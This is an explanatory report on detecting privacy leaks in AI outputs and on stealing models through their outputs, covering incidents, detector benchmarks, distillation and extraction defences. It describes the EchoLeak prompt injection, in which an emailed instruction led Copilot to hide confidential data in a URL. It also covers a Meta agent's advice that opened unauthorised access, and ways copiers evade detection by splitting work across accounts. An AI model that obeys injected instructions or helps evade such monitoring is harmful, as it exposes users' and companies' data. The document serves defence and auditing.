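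The last source is another user's session. In the first scenario in OWASP's *LLM06*, its entry on sensitive disclosure, someone receives a stranger's data while using the application normally. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, from the financial software foundation FINOS, tells firms to check how a provider separates its customers and whether it reuses stored computation between requests to save money. A reviewer would need a log that records who owns each stored or fetched item and which account received it. FINOS also suggests planting canaries in one's own prompts, since nobody else should receive them.

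Without access to such records, a user may be unable to tell a leak from an invention. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical records during ordinary use of ChatGPT. The bug-bounty programme first closed the report as not reproducible, then reopened it. OpenAI fixed an underlying issue and paid $2,000, but did not confirm that the records were real or belonged to another user. Repeating the prompt would not have settled whether they were real, because models can invent convincing patient details. Someone at OpenAI would have had to search other users' stored data for the same details.

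### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors look for text in a known format, such as four groups of four digits for a payment card number, or a fixed prefix followed by a certain number of characters for a cloud service's access key. A program can check outputs against many such patterns quickly, but it will also flag order numbers and tracking codes that happen to have the same format.

A checksum can remove most of these. Payment card numbers satisfy the Luhn test, which has three steps:

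1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Where doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add everything up. The card number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes the Luhn check for card numbers, although it is only a dummy that programmers use to test payment systems. Doubling every second digit, starting with the first, turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s. Those digits add up to 22, and the other eight 1s bring the total to 30, which passes because it is a multiple of 10.

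The Luhn test adds the final digit without doubling it, so for any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits brings the total to a multiple of 10. One random 16-digit number in ten will therefore pass. If a month's outputs contain 50,000 order numbers of 16 digits and 20 real card numbers, about 5,000 order numbers will pass along with all 20 cards, which gives a precision of 20 ÷ 5,020, or 0.4%. This is ten times better than matching the 16-digit pattern alone, but a reviewer would still open about 250 false alarms for every real card.

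The test also discards some real leaks. A card number that the model reproduces with one wrong digit will always fail, so the checker ignores it. The checker also misses partial numbers such as "card ending in 4327", which have too few digits to test.

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) first use the surrounding words to detect personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and card numbers, and leave checksums to a later stage. Under their rules, the detector should ignore 4111 1111 1111 1111 if the text describes it as an order number, but flag any value the text describes as a card number, even if it is partial or fails the checksum.

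Published results for pattern-based detection of card numbers vary widely. They are often given as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, which reaches 100% only if the detector makes no mistakes. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rules scored 95.5% on bank cards and 100% on access tokens. In *PIIBench* (2026), Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio found none of 23 card numbers, although it has a rule for them. One possible reason is that the test data contained made-up numbers, most of which would fail a checksum. An operator should therefore test its rules on numbers like those in its own log.

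Passwords are harder to find than keys because people can choose almost anything. *Surprise Masking* (2026) looks for text that a language model predicts poorly, which usually includes random passwords. This method scored an F1 of only 47% on CredData, a collection of real and apparent credentials from program code. Comparing text with a list of passwords works much better, but a company will not have a list of its customers' passwords.

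### Trained recognisers

Names and addresses follow no fixed format, so detectors have to learn them from examples. A trained recogniser reads the whole text and scores each token for each category, such as "person" or "address". It then joins neighbouring tokens with high scores for the same category into one detected item. Because the recogniser uses the surrounding words, it can learn that Florence is a person in "Florence rang about her claim" and a city in "our hotel in Florence".

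Several evaluations from 2026 report precision and the true-positive rate, which this literature calls recall. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran Presidio on tutoring conversations. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested OpenAI's detector on 32 benchmarks, and *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) tested the same detector on legal and medical text. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used Qwen, a general language model, as the detector.

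| Detector | Material | True-positive rate | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Maths tutoring | 75% | 25% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Most types of personal data | 70–85% | 31–54% | Uppala |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Legal and medical text | 64–67% | 25–27% | *GLiNER2-PII* |
| Qwen | Text unlike the usual test data | 79% | 92% | *Mind the Gap* |

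Presidio did badly on the tutoring conversations because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Qwen's precision was much higher, but its true-positive rate fell below the 92% it had reached on more familiar text. *Mind the Gap* also describes its scoring as lenient. All these figures come from test sets with plenty of personal data, so precision would be lower in an ordinary log, where such data is rarer.

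Scores also vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Uppala found that Privacy Filter had F1 scores of 78% for email addresses and 76% for phone numbers, but only 49% for postal addresses and 40% for names. Its scores fell to about 4% on Arabic text. In *Mind the Gap*, Qwen had the best overall score but missed 22% of names in the unfamiliar text, while spaCy, a conventional language-processing tool, found 95% of the names. Presidio found every US social security number. Combining detectors therefore makes sense, and *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that production systems often use patterns, name recognisers and other classifiers together.

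Large language models are better at finding disguised or partial personal data. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found only 2% of partial items. Running a large model on every output would be expensive, so Hsu and Berlin propose screening outputs with a small recogniser first and using more expensive checks only on what it flags. Their recogniser handles about 60 texts a second on one graphics processor, or roughly five million a day.

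The detector's thresholds were set on 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations so that each category had a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. It then found 97.6% of the card numbers in one synthetic test set and 99.7% in another. Suppose an operator runs it on a million conversations, 1,000 of which contain a card number. With a detection rate of 97.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would find 976 of them and raise about 999 false alarms, for a precision of 49%. But most of the real numbers would be cards that customers had typed in themselves. If only 20 of the 1,000 were leaks, about one flag in a hundred would identify a leak.

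Errors and disagreements in the test data can distort even these figures. In one of Hsu and Berlin's test sets, the original labels marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data so that each label required such evidence. With the same predictions, the detector found 92% of social security numbers by the new labels and 24% by the original ones. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) also reports that many of the filter's apparent mistakes were correct answers that the dataset had labelled wrongly.

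The types of private data that detectors find most reliably may also leak least. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks involving email, calendars and other applications. On average, the agents leaked credit-card information in 17% of the relevant cases and social security numbers in 29%, but booking details in 77% and personal preferences in 85%. Patterns and checksums can't detect an email that tells a colleague about someone's hotel booking. A recogniser can pick out the hotel's name, but the name doesn't show whether the colleague should have been told.

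### Comparing an output with what the user may read

Source comparison traces the private details in an output back to where the assistant got them, and checks whether this user may read that source. A program can do this in four steps:

1. A recogniser picks out names, numbers, addresses and dates in the output.
2. The program drops any that the user supplied.
3. It searches for the rest in the documents, memory and tool results that the assistant had available.
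4. For each match, it checks the user's permission to read the source.

For example, a customer asks when the surveyor will come to 14 Mill Lane. The assistant replies that Tom Okafor will be there on 9 June, straight after visiting Clara Reid at number 16. The program ignores 14 Mill Lane because the customer typed it. It doesn't flag the surveyor's name or the date because both are in the customer's own claim file. It flags Clara Reid's name and address because it finds them only in the surveyor's diary, which customers may not read.

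*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) uses a similar method to measure leaks over ten-turn conversations. Its detector compares each answer with a list of personal details from the Enron emails, a public collection of a failed energy company's correspondence, and ignores anything already in the model's input. The researchers also excluded details from fetched documents because they were looking for memorised training data. An operator checking whether users received data they weren't entitled to see has to include those details, since fetched documents are a likely source of the leak.

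Permissions for whole documents can be too crude. If the date of the customer's appointment had been only in the surveyor's diary, the program would have flagged it too, although the customer was entitled to know it. Dong and colleagues address this with a monitor that checks each field of a tool call against the purpose and destination before the call goes out, but somebody has to write the rules for every kind of data and every tool. The permissions may also be wrong. If a company has left its salary folder open to all staff, the program will not flag an answer that quotes from it.

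Some details will match nothing. They could come from the model's training data, which only corpus matching could trace, or from another user's session, or they could be fabricated. The program also misses leaks that don't repeat the source's wording. For example, if the assistant says that the surveyor is coming from "the house next door", it reveals, without giving the neighbour's name or address, that she made a claim.

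### ChatGPT in March 2023

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and the next request received it, even if it was for a different user. This usually caused an error, but if the data happened to be of the expected type, the system treated the reply as valid. At 1 a.m. that day, OpenAI had made a change that caused many more cancellations.

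Some users could also have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI estimated this may have affected 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, though it believed very few people had seen anyone else's data.

An output log would almost certainly not have shown the fault. The model had answered the right people, and the log would have stored those answers under the right accounts. The mix-up happened when the website fetched stored information to display, and the payment details had never passed through the model. A pattern or checksum search of the account pages would have found no card numbers, because such a search needs more than four digits. A recogniser such as Hsu and Berlin's might have flagged the last four digits, but it could not have identified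 whose card they belonged to.

The evidence needed was a record of each delivery from the cache, showing which account requested the data and which account owned it. OpenAI later added a check that the two accounts match, and improved its logging to show when the fault occurred. It had to correlate several data sources to identify the people affected, which suggests that no single log was enough to identify them.

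Other leaks from chat services also bypass the model. *Penny for Your Prompts* studies tracking scripts on chatbots' web pages, which can copy parts of a conversation and send them to outside companies. An output log records the conversation but doesn't show that parts of it were copied.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could have used it to steal a company's data by emailing an employee. The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could fetch this email along with the company's own files, follow the instructions, and put confidential details inside a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted the address automatically, which sent the details to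 the attacker. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

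In this case the leak was in the output, so a log of the complete answer would have contained it, but it would have been hard to detect. A log that kept only the text visible to the employee would have lost the web address. A recogniser might have missed the details because they were encoded, and source comparison would have found nothing wrong, because the employee was entitled to every file that Copilot used. Checking the destination would have been more promising, but the attack passed the data through a trusted Microsoft service, so a simple list of approved sites would have let it through. The clearest warning would have been a stranger's email among the fetched documents together with an unusually long web address in the answer.

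A deployer may not have these records. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in a ChatGPT research agent with access to a user's Gmail account. The agent sent the stolen data directly from OpenAI's systems, so only OpenAI could have logged the request. The user's browser and the employer's device monitoring might have shown no sign of it.

### Two incidents of 2026

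In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was using emails marked "confidential", although their companies had set a policy to prevent this. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the fault. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that the fault affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and that a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

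Whether this was a disclosure depends on who received the answers. If Copilot summarised an employee's own email for that employee, it broke the company's rule but revealed nothing the employee was not entitled to know. Source comparison would not have flagged the answer, because the employee could read the email. To find the fault, a reviewer would have needed each fetched email's confidentiality label and the policy in force. A log could store both in a few characters. The text of the answers would have helped little, because a summary of a confidential email can look like any other summary.

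In the other incident, an internal AI agent at Meta gave an employee inaccurate advice. As a result, staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, but said that "no user data was mishandled". Such advice need not contain private data, so a detector that searches outputs for private data could miss it. An investigator would have to connect the advice with a separate record of who gained access to what, and when.

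## What can be stolen from a model through its outputs

A model's answers can reveal private data. Someone who collects enough of them can also work out some of the model's parameters or train another model to behave like it. People call either of these model theft, and they also use the term for copying the model's files or obtaining its hidden reasoning.

| What the copier takes | What the copier ends up with | What an output log could show |
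|---|---|---|
| The weight files | The complete model | Nothing |
| Parameters calculated from next-token scores | The model's internal width, and perhaps its last layer | Many requests for scores, if the log records request settings |
| Answers for training a student | A different model with some of the same abilities | The requests, but not the training |
| Hidden reasoning | The working behind the answers, which is good training material | The leaked reasoning, if the provider compares it with the output |

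*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes two goals in copying a model. A high-fidelity copy gives nearly the same output as the original for every input, while a high-accuracy copy only has to perform as well on some kind of task. Stolen weight files give perfect fidelity. Distillation usually aims at accuracy, so a student model can program almost as well as its teacher and still answer most questions in different words.

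### Copying the weight files

A provider stores a model's parameters, also called its weights, in files. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who breaks into the provider's network and copies these files can run the model without paying for it, or remove its safeguards by training it further.

An intruder who steals a model's weights never has to send the model a prompt, so the breach leaves no trace in the output log, and a log with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that the weights are safe. The evidence would be in records of logins, file access and network transfers. The log also won't contain anything the thief later asks the stolen copy, because that copy runs on other machines. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the protections for Claude Opus 4 covered the security of the weights separately from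 the safeguards on the deployed model.

### Recovering parameters from next-token scores

Before a language model chooses a token, it has reduced everything it has read to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the result is a score for every token:

scores = matrix × hidden vector

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used the fact that the hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In the Llama models they describe, the vector's length, called the hidden dimension, was between 4,096 and 8,192, while the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, each with its own score. The scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and the way they vary together reveals the hidden dimension.

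Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The table shows its matrix and the scores it outputs after each of three prompts, with each prompt's hidden vector in the heading.

| Token | Row of the matrix | Prompt A (3, 1) | Prompt B (1, 2) | Prompt C (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| policy | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| water | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
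| roof | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| the | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The score for "roof" after prompt A is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that, in every row, the score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit such a rule. The scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of the scores for A and B, because its hidden vector is a mixture of theirs. The rank is the smallest number of lists from which all the others can be made, which here is two, the same as the hidden dimension.

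The outsider can also learn most of the information in the matrix. The lists for A and B, placed side by side, equal the true matrix multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. Further prompts cannot identify this two-by-two matrix, because a model that used the lists as its matrix, with suitably adjusted hidden vectors, would give exactly the same scores.

In a real model, rounding errors keep any list from being an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of the stacked scores, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they suddenly become tiny. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the number of large values stopped growing at 2,048, its true hidden dimension. The method's estimate was within one of the published dimension for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small,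 it gave 757 instead of the published 768, and the researchers found that the model really uses only 757 dimensions.

The researchers then applied the attack to commercial models. For under $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. For under $200, they found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000.

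A thief could do little with this matrix alone. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it would hold about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model's parameters, and it could not answer a question without the rest. But the hidden dimension gives an idea of a model's size, which providers often keep secret, and the last layer might help with later attacks. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the shape of the scores can narrow down the unknown part of the matrix and looks for signs of the layer beneath it.

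The attack worked on interfaces that returned token probabilities or let callers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to extract its matrices, deleted the data afterwards, and told every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. In an output log, a new attempt could appear as thousands of random prompts from callers using these features. A log that kept only the text would lack the request settings needed to explain those prompts.

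### How distillation works

Distillation doesn't require access to scores or parameters. In its usual form it has five steps:

1. The developer chooses an ability to copy, such as fixing bugs, and a student model to train.
2. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts that call for this ability and saves the answers.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
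4. A training program shows the student each prompt and adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's answer more likely.
5. The developer tests the student and often trains it further by other methods.

The provider can log only the second step. The rest happens on the developer's own computers.

In the fourth step, the program measures the student's error as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to each token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "111,000" and the student gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the error falls to 0.22. Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?* explains that in the original version of distillation, from 2015, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token. A student that learns from an ordinary chat service gets only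 the tokens the teacher chose.

The fifth step often involves reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and the training program reinforces the correct ones. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) compared reinforcement learning with distillation on maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always gave higher accuracy than distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest. Distillation helped because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce, and distillation made the student more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts.

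A large collection of a teacher model's answers doesn't guarantee a good student model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. For scale, it mentions that one set of training examples for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. A provider can count the tokens that a suspicious customer received, but the count doesn't measure how much the customer's model improved.

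### What makes an output valuable to a student

Training on an output pushes the student's parameters in a certain direction. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, count the output as valuable if a push in that direction also reduces the student's errors on the task it is meant to learn. One way to estimate this is:

value = −(gradient of the task error) · (gradient of the output's log-probability)

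A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose a student has only two parameters. Its errors fall at a rate of one as the first increases and do not depend on the second. An output that changes the parameters by (0.8, 0.1) has a value of 0.8. One that changes them by (−0.1, 0.9) has a value of −0.1, although it changes the student slightly more.

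Allouah and colleagues give an example of each kind. In the valuable one, the teacher calculates how far Jack drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. It multiplies 37,000 by the three four-month periods in a year to get 111,000 miles, then by nine to get 999,000. In the other, the teacher begins a problem about a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

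The value of an output also depends on what the student can already do. A worked solution to Jack's problem could help a small model but would teach a strong one almost nothing. The provider doesn't know which model the student is, so at best it can use a stand-in model to estimate the value of the outputs in its log.

Even short outputs that contain no reasoning can be valuable. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it accused of copying Claude had asked the model to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so "6 out of 10" may be as useful as a page of explanation. Others may want the model to invent tens of thousands of tasks for a student model to practise on. Allouah and colleagues also list records of tool use, corrections of errors, and feedback on attempted solutions. A detector that looked only for requests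 to explain the reasoning would miss much of this.

### Full and summarised reasoning

Hidden reasoning can be more valuable to a student model than the answer because it includes the intermediate steps, so providers usually show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes people who obtained this reasoning by manipulating the model through its normal interface, without breaking the reasoning's encryption or getting into a database.

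A single log record can be enough for a provider to detect the theft of hidden reasoning, because the provider has both the reasoning and the output. It can search the output for long runs of words from the reasoning, just as it would search for copied training data. Both searches miss copies that have been translated or reworded. A deployer that receives only a summary of the reasoning can't make this comparison.

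Some requests produce similar material without exposing anything hidden. Anthropic saw prompts that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine, step by step, the reasoning behind that answer. Claude's reply would be newly written and needn't match any stored reasoning, so comparing the two would find nothing. The provider would have to recognise the request itself, but a teacher preparing a maths lesson might send a similar one.

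A tester can measure how much more a student model learns from another model's full reasoning than from summaries of it by training one student on each. Suppose the student trained on full reasoning solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and the student trained on summaries solves 70%. The advantage of full reasoning is then 10 percentage points, or 50 problems. To find out how much the second student learned from the summaries, the tester would also have to compare it with the same model before training.

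In tests by Allouah and colleagues, student models learned a useful amount from the summaries of commercial models. Javaheri and colleagues found that protections of this kind weaken once the student gets further training.

OpenAI's results were more favourable to summaries as a defence. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students trained on the exact reasoning still did better than those trained on summaries. The studies differed in their tasks and amount of further training, so both findings may be right. A provider can reasonably expect summaries to slow a copier down, but shouldn't rely on them to stop a well-equipped laboratory.

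OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the November 2026 post that O'Shei summarises, separates protecting individual requests and responses from investigating coordinated campaigns. To protect individual responses, OpenAI checks for hidden reasoning in the instructions that a model sends to outside tools. If a user edits an earlier message, the API also drops the reasoning that came after it. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have reduced the amount of data copiers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%.

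These measures also affect honest customers. Anthropic warns that a similar change to its own API may require developers to adjust software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning more generally, because users pay for the reasoning and it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Without it, they may not notice until the process has done something destructive.

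### Outputs altered to teach less

A provider can show a model's reasoning in a form that is harder to learn from, instead of hiding it. A model often has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and some are more useful than others for training a student model. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which continuations are most useful, and makes the teacher model less likely to pick them.

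In Allouah and colleagues' framework, the best version of this defence multiplies each output's probability by e^(−λ*v*), where *v* is the output's value to a student and λ sets the strength of the defence, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the teacher writes out a calculation in full (value 1) 60% of the time and skips it (value 0) 40% of the time. With λ = 1, the defended teacher would write it out only 36% of the time.

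The student can respond by giving more weight to the useful examples. If it weights each full calculation e times (about 2.7 times) as heavily as each skipped one, it again learns from a mixture of 60% and 40%. A real student has to estimate which examples are useful, so it won't recover everything. But when Allouah and colleagues tested the strongest existing defences on two sets of maths problems, students that reweighted their examples reached about 50% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than students that treated all examples alike. Testing such a defence only on students that don't reweight will therefore overestimate how well it works.

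Unless the provider already knows who is copying its model, it has to apply the defence to every user. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 80 problems in 100 would solve 72, 56 or 11. The researchers think even the mildest setting would probably reduce accuracy too much for a commercial service.

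Running the stand-in model also takes time. On one set of school maths problems, Allouah and colleagues measured an overhead of 2.9 times the teacher's normal time for the leading defence and about 1.6 times for a simpler defence of their own.

Antidistillation sampling can make a model's reasoning unreadable even when its answer is right. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that it sometimes made a model switch languages in the middle of an English problem, or fill its reasoning with meaningless fragments, before giving the correct answer. If an insurer's staff had to check an assistant's reasoning before approving a payment, they could not use text like this. A provider that measured only whether answers were correct would not notice the problem.

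Dao and colleagues propose training a small addition to the teacher in advance, so the teacher needs no second model while answering. The provider can set the addition's strength anywhere from zero to full. They report that this makes imitation much less successful while keeping the teacher's accuracy and fluency close to normal. The defence assumes a student that learns from the text in the standard way, so the results of Allouah and colleagues are a reason to test it against students that select their examples.

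### Where ordinary use ends

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The training can be identical in both, so it is hard to tell them apart from a log.

A company with a contract to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model) might send the provider two million requests, all built on a few templates and all about tax law. Anthropic lists massive volume in a few areas, repetitive structure and content valuable for training as the hallmarks of a distillation attack, and these requests would show all three. Only the contract makes this use legitimate, so the investigator has to check it as well as the log.

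Benchmark runs also look suspicious. A research group that ran the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times would collect 5,000 long records of expert programming, from prompts that were nearly all alike. Web Directions' *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat*, a summary of a discussion between AI researchers, mentions that distillation is hard to tell from large-scale evaluation. The provider's log would be the same whether the group only published its scores and deleted the answers, or trained a model on the answers a year later, which would make the requests part of a distillation.

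A customer might break a provider's terms without otherwise resembling a thief. Suppose a small start-up pays for an account under its own name and uses 3,000 of the model's answers to train a program that sorts customer emails, although the provider's terms forbid training any model on its outputs. The provider could fairly call this a breach of contract and ask the start-up to stop. But the start-up took little and was not trying to build a rival, so using "theft" for both this case and a campaign with thousands of false accounts would make the word almost useless.

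A laboratory can train on a model's outputs without dealing with the provider. People post conversations with chatbots on forums and in public datasets, and a laboratory can collect millions of them from the web without opening an account or accepting any terms. It may not know which pages a model wrote. The model it trains can learn from them just as it would from answers the laboratory had bought, though whether this is theft is debatable. The provider's log would contain the original conversations, but a search would not reveal the laboratory's use of them because they would be under the accounts of thousands of people with no connection to it.

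### Selling outputs and selling capability

Some researchers doubt that a provider can sell a model's outputs without also selling its capability. Allouah and colleagues argue that the qualities that make outputs useful to customers also make a model easier to imitate. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and someone copying the model may want for training a student model. Leaving out steps makes the proof less useful to both. Maxim AI, which sells tools to AI developers, adds that the way models acquire their abilities makes it hard to separate "illicit extraction" from how the whole field operates.

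Providers reply that the copier's behaviour is what makes the copying wrong. Anthropic accuses the laboratories of using fraudulent accounts and resellers to get around its terms and regional restrictions, which an honest customer doesn't need to do. It also says that copying lets a competitor gain abilities for a fraction of the time and money they took to develop, and that the copy is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons.

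The argument about conduct is the strongest of these, because using false identities and reselling access are wrong no matter who owns the answers, and both leave evidence. But it doesn't cover someone who copies a model using their real name and a valid account. The argument about cost is weaker when providers trained their own models on text that others paid to produce. The argument about safeguards is serious, but it applies equally to a dangerous model trained without copying, and the company making the argument has a commercial interest in limiting its rivals.

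Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The experiments on altered outputs show that this is hard when the provider has to treat every request alike. It is easier if the provider can first identify requests from someone copying the model, and Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences acting on whole batches of requests could be more effective than those that protect one answer at a time.

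## Detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

A provider can treat copiers differently from customers only if it can identify them, and a single query contains very little evidence of who sent it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested two detectors that score each query separately. Given one query from an extraction attack and one ordinary query, the first detector scored the attack query higher 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The second did so 70.1% of the time.

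Detectors of extraction therefore usually judge a whole traffic window. The provider has to decide whose requests to put in it.

| Whose requests | What the window can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One account | A customer whose requests are unusually numerous or uniform | A copier can divide the work among many accounts |
| A linked group of accounts | Work divided among accounts | Some links will be missing and others wrong |
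| The whole service | A change in overall traffic, without any need for links | The copier's requests may be a tiny share of the total |

Rate limits show the weakness of judging accounts separately. In OWASP's example, an attack needs 10,000 requests. If each account may send one request a minute, a single account would need about seven days, but 100 accounts could finish in 100 minutes. OWASP also suggests capping total use, but in a busy service, a cap low enough to stop the attack would also block many customers.

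A copier with many accounts doesn't need to use any of them heavily. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) consider a copier with one account fairly easy to catch, because collecting enough data quickly takes a high rate of requests. They consider copying much harder to detect when it is spread across hundreds of accounts that each behave like an ordinary user.

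*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates a copying account that sends about 132 requests a day and a heavy legitimate user that sends about 125, so volume hardly separates them. The copier's requests come at more regular intervals, and its prompts vary less in wording. These figures are settings that the researchers chose, so they show where one might look for a difference but not how large it is in practice. The simulated legitimate user sends only a quarter of its traffic through the API. An insurer's overnight job that summarises claims is also legitimate, but it would send all of its traffic that way, at regular intervals and from one template.

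### PRADA and SEAT

Early detectors protected image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, noticed that people who copied such models often submitted artificial images, made by altering earlier ones in a controlled way. Their detector works in four steps:

1. The model assigns a customer's new image to a category, such as "stop sign".
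2. PRADA measures the distance from this image to the nearest earlier one that it has kept from the same customer and category.
3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and tests how well the rest fit a normal distribution, or bell curve.
4. It raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. Artificial images tend to lie at a few fixed distances from earlier ones, which produces spikes in the distribution.

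On a model that recognised handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms among the simulated customers. On a model that recognised traffic signs, it missed one of four attacks at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught all four with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but Juuti and colleagues calculated that rate without including a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. This honest customer caused many false alarms at the stricter threshold. They also acknowledged that PRADA fails if an attacker spreads the queries over enough customer accounts, because it examines each account separately.

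Extraction queries often differ from ordinary ones in how similar they are to one another, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). SEAT, from 2021, uses a trained encoder to measure this similarity among an account's queries. Too many closely matching pairs suggest that someone is submitting variations on the same inputs. According to Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind OLMoTrace), SEAT had a false-positive rate below 0.05% in its original tests on images, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

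Neither method worked when Liu and colleagues applied it unchanged to text. PRADA flagged 49.0% of the attackers' query streams and 51.6% of the innocent ones. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of innocent users. A person copying a language model can ask thousands of different, naturally worded questions, so the distances between them may look normal.

### Comparing a window with past traffic

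Liu and colleagues instead test whether a window, taken as a whole, resembles the traffic that the service normally receives. The detector turns each query into an embedding (a list of numbers that reflects its meaning), then compares the new window with a batch of past queries using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In words, its square is:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

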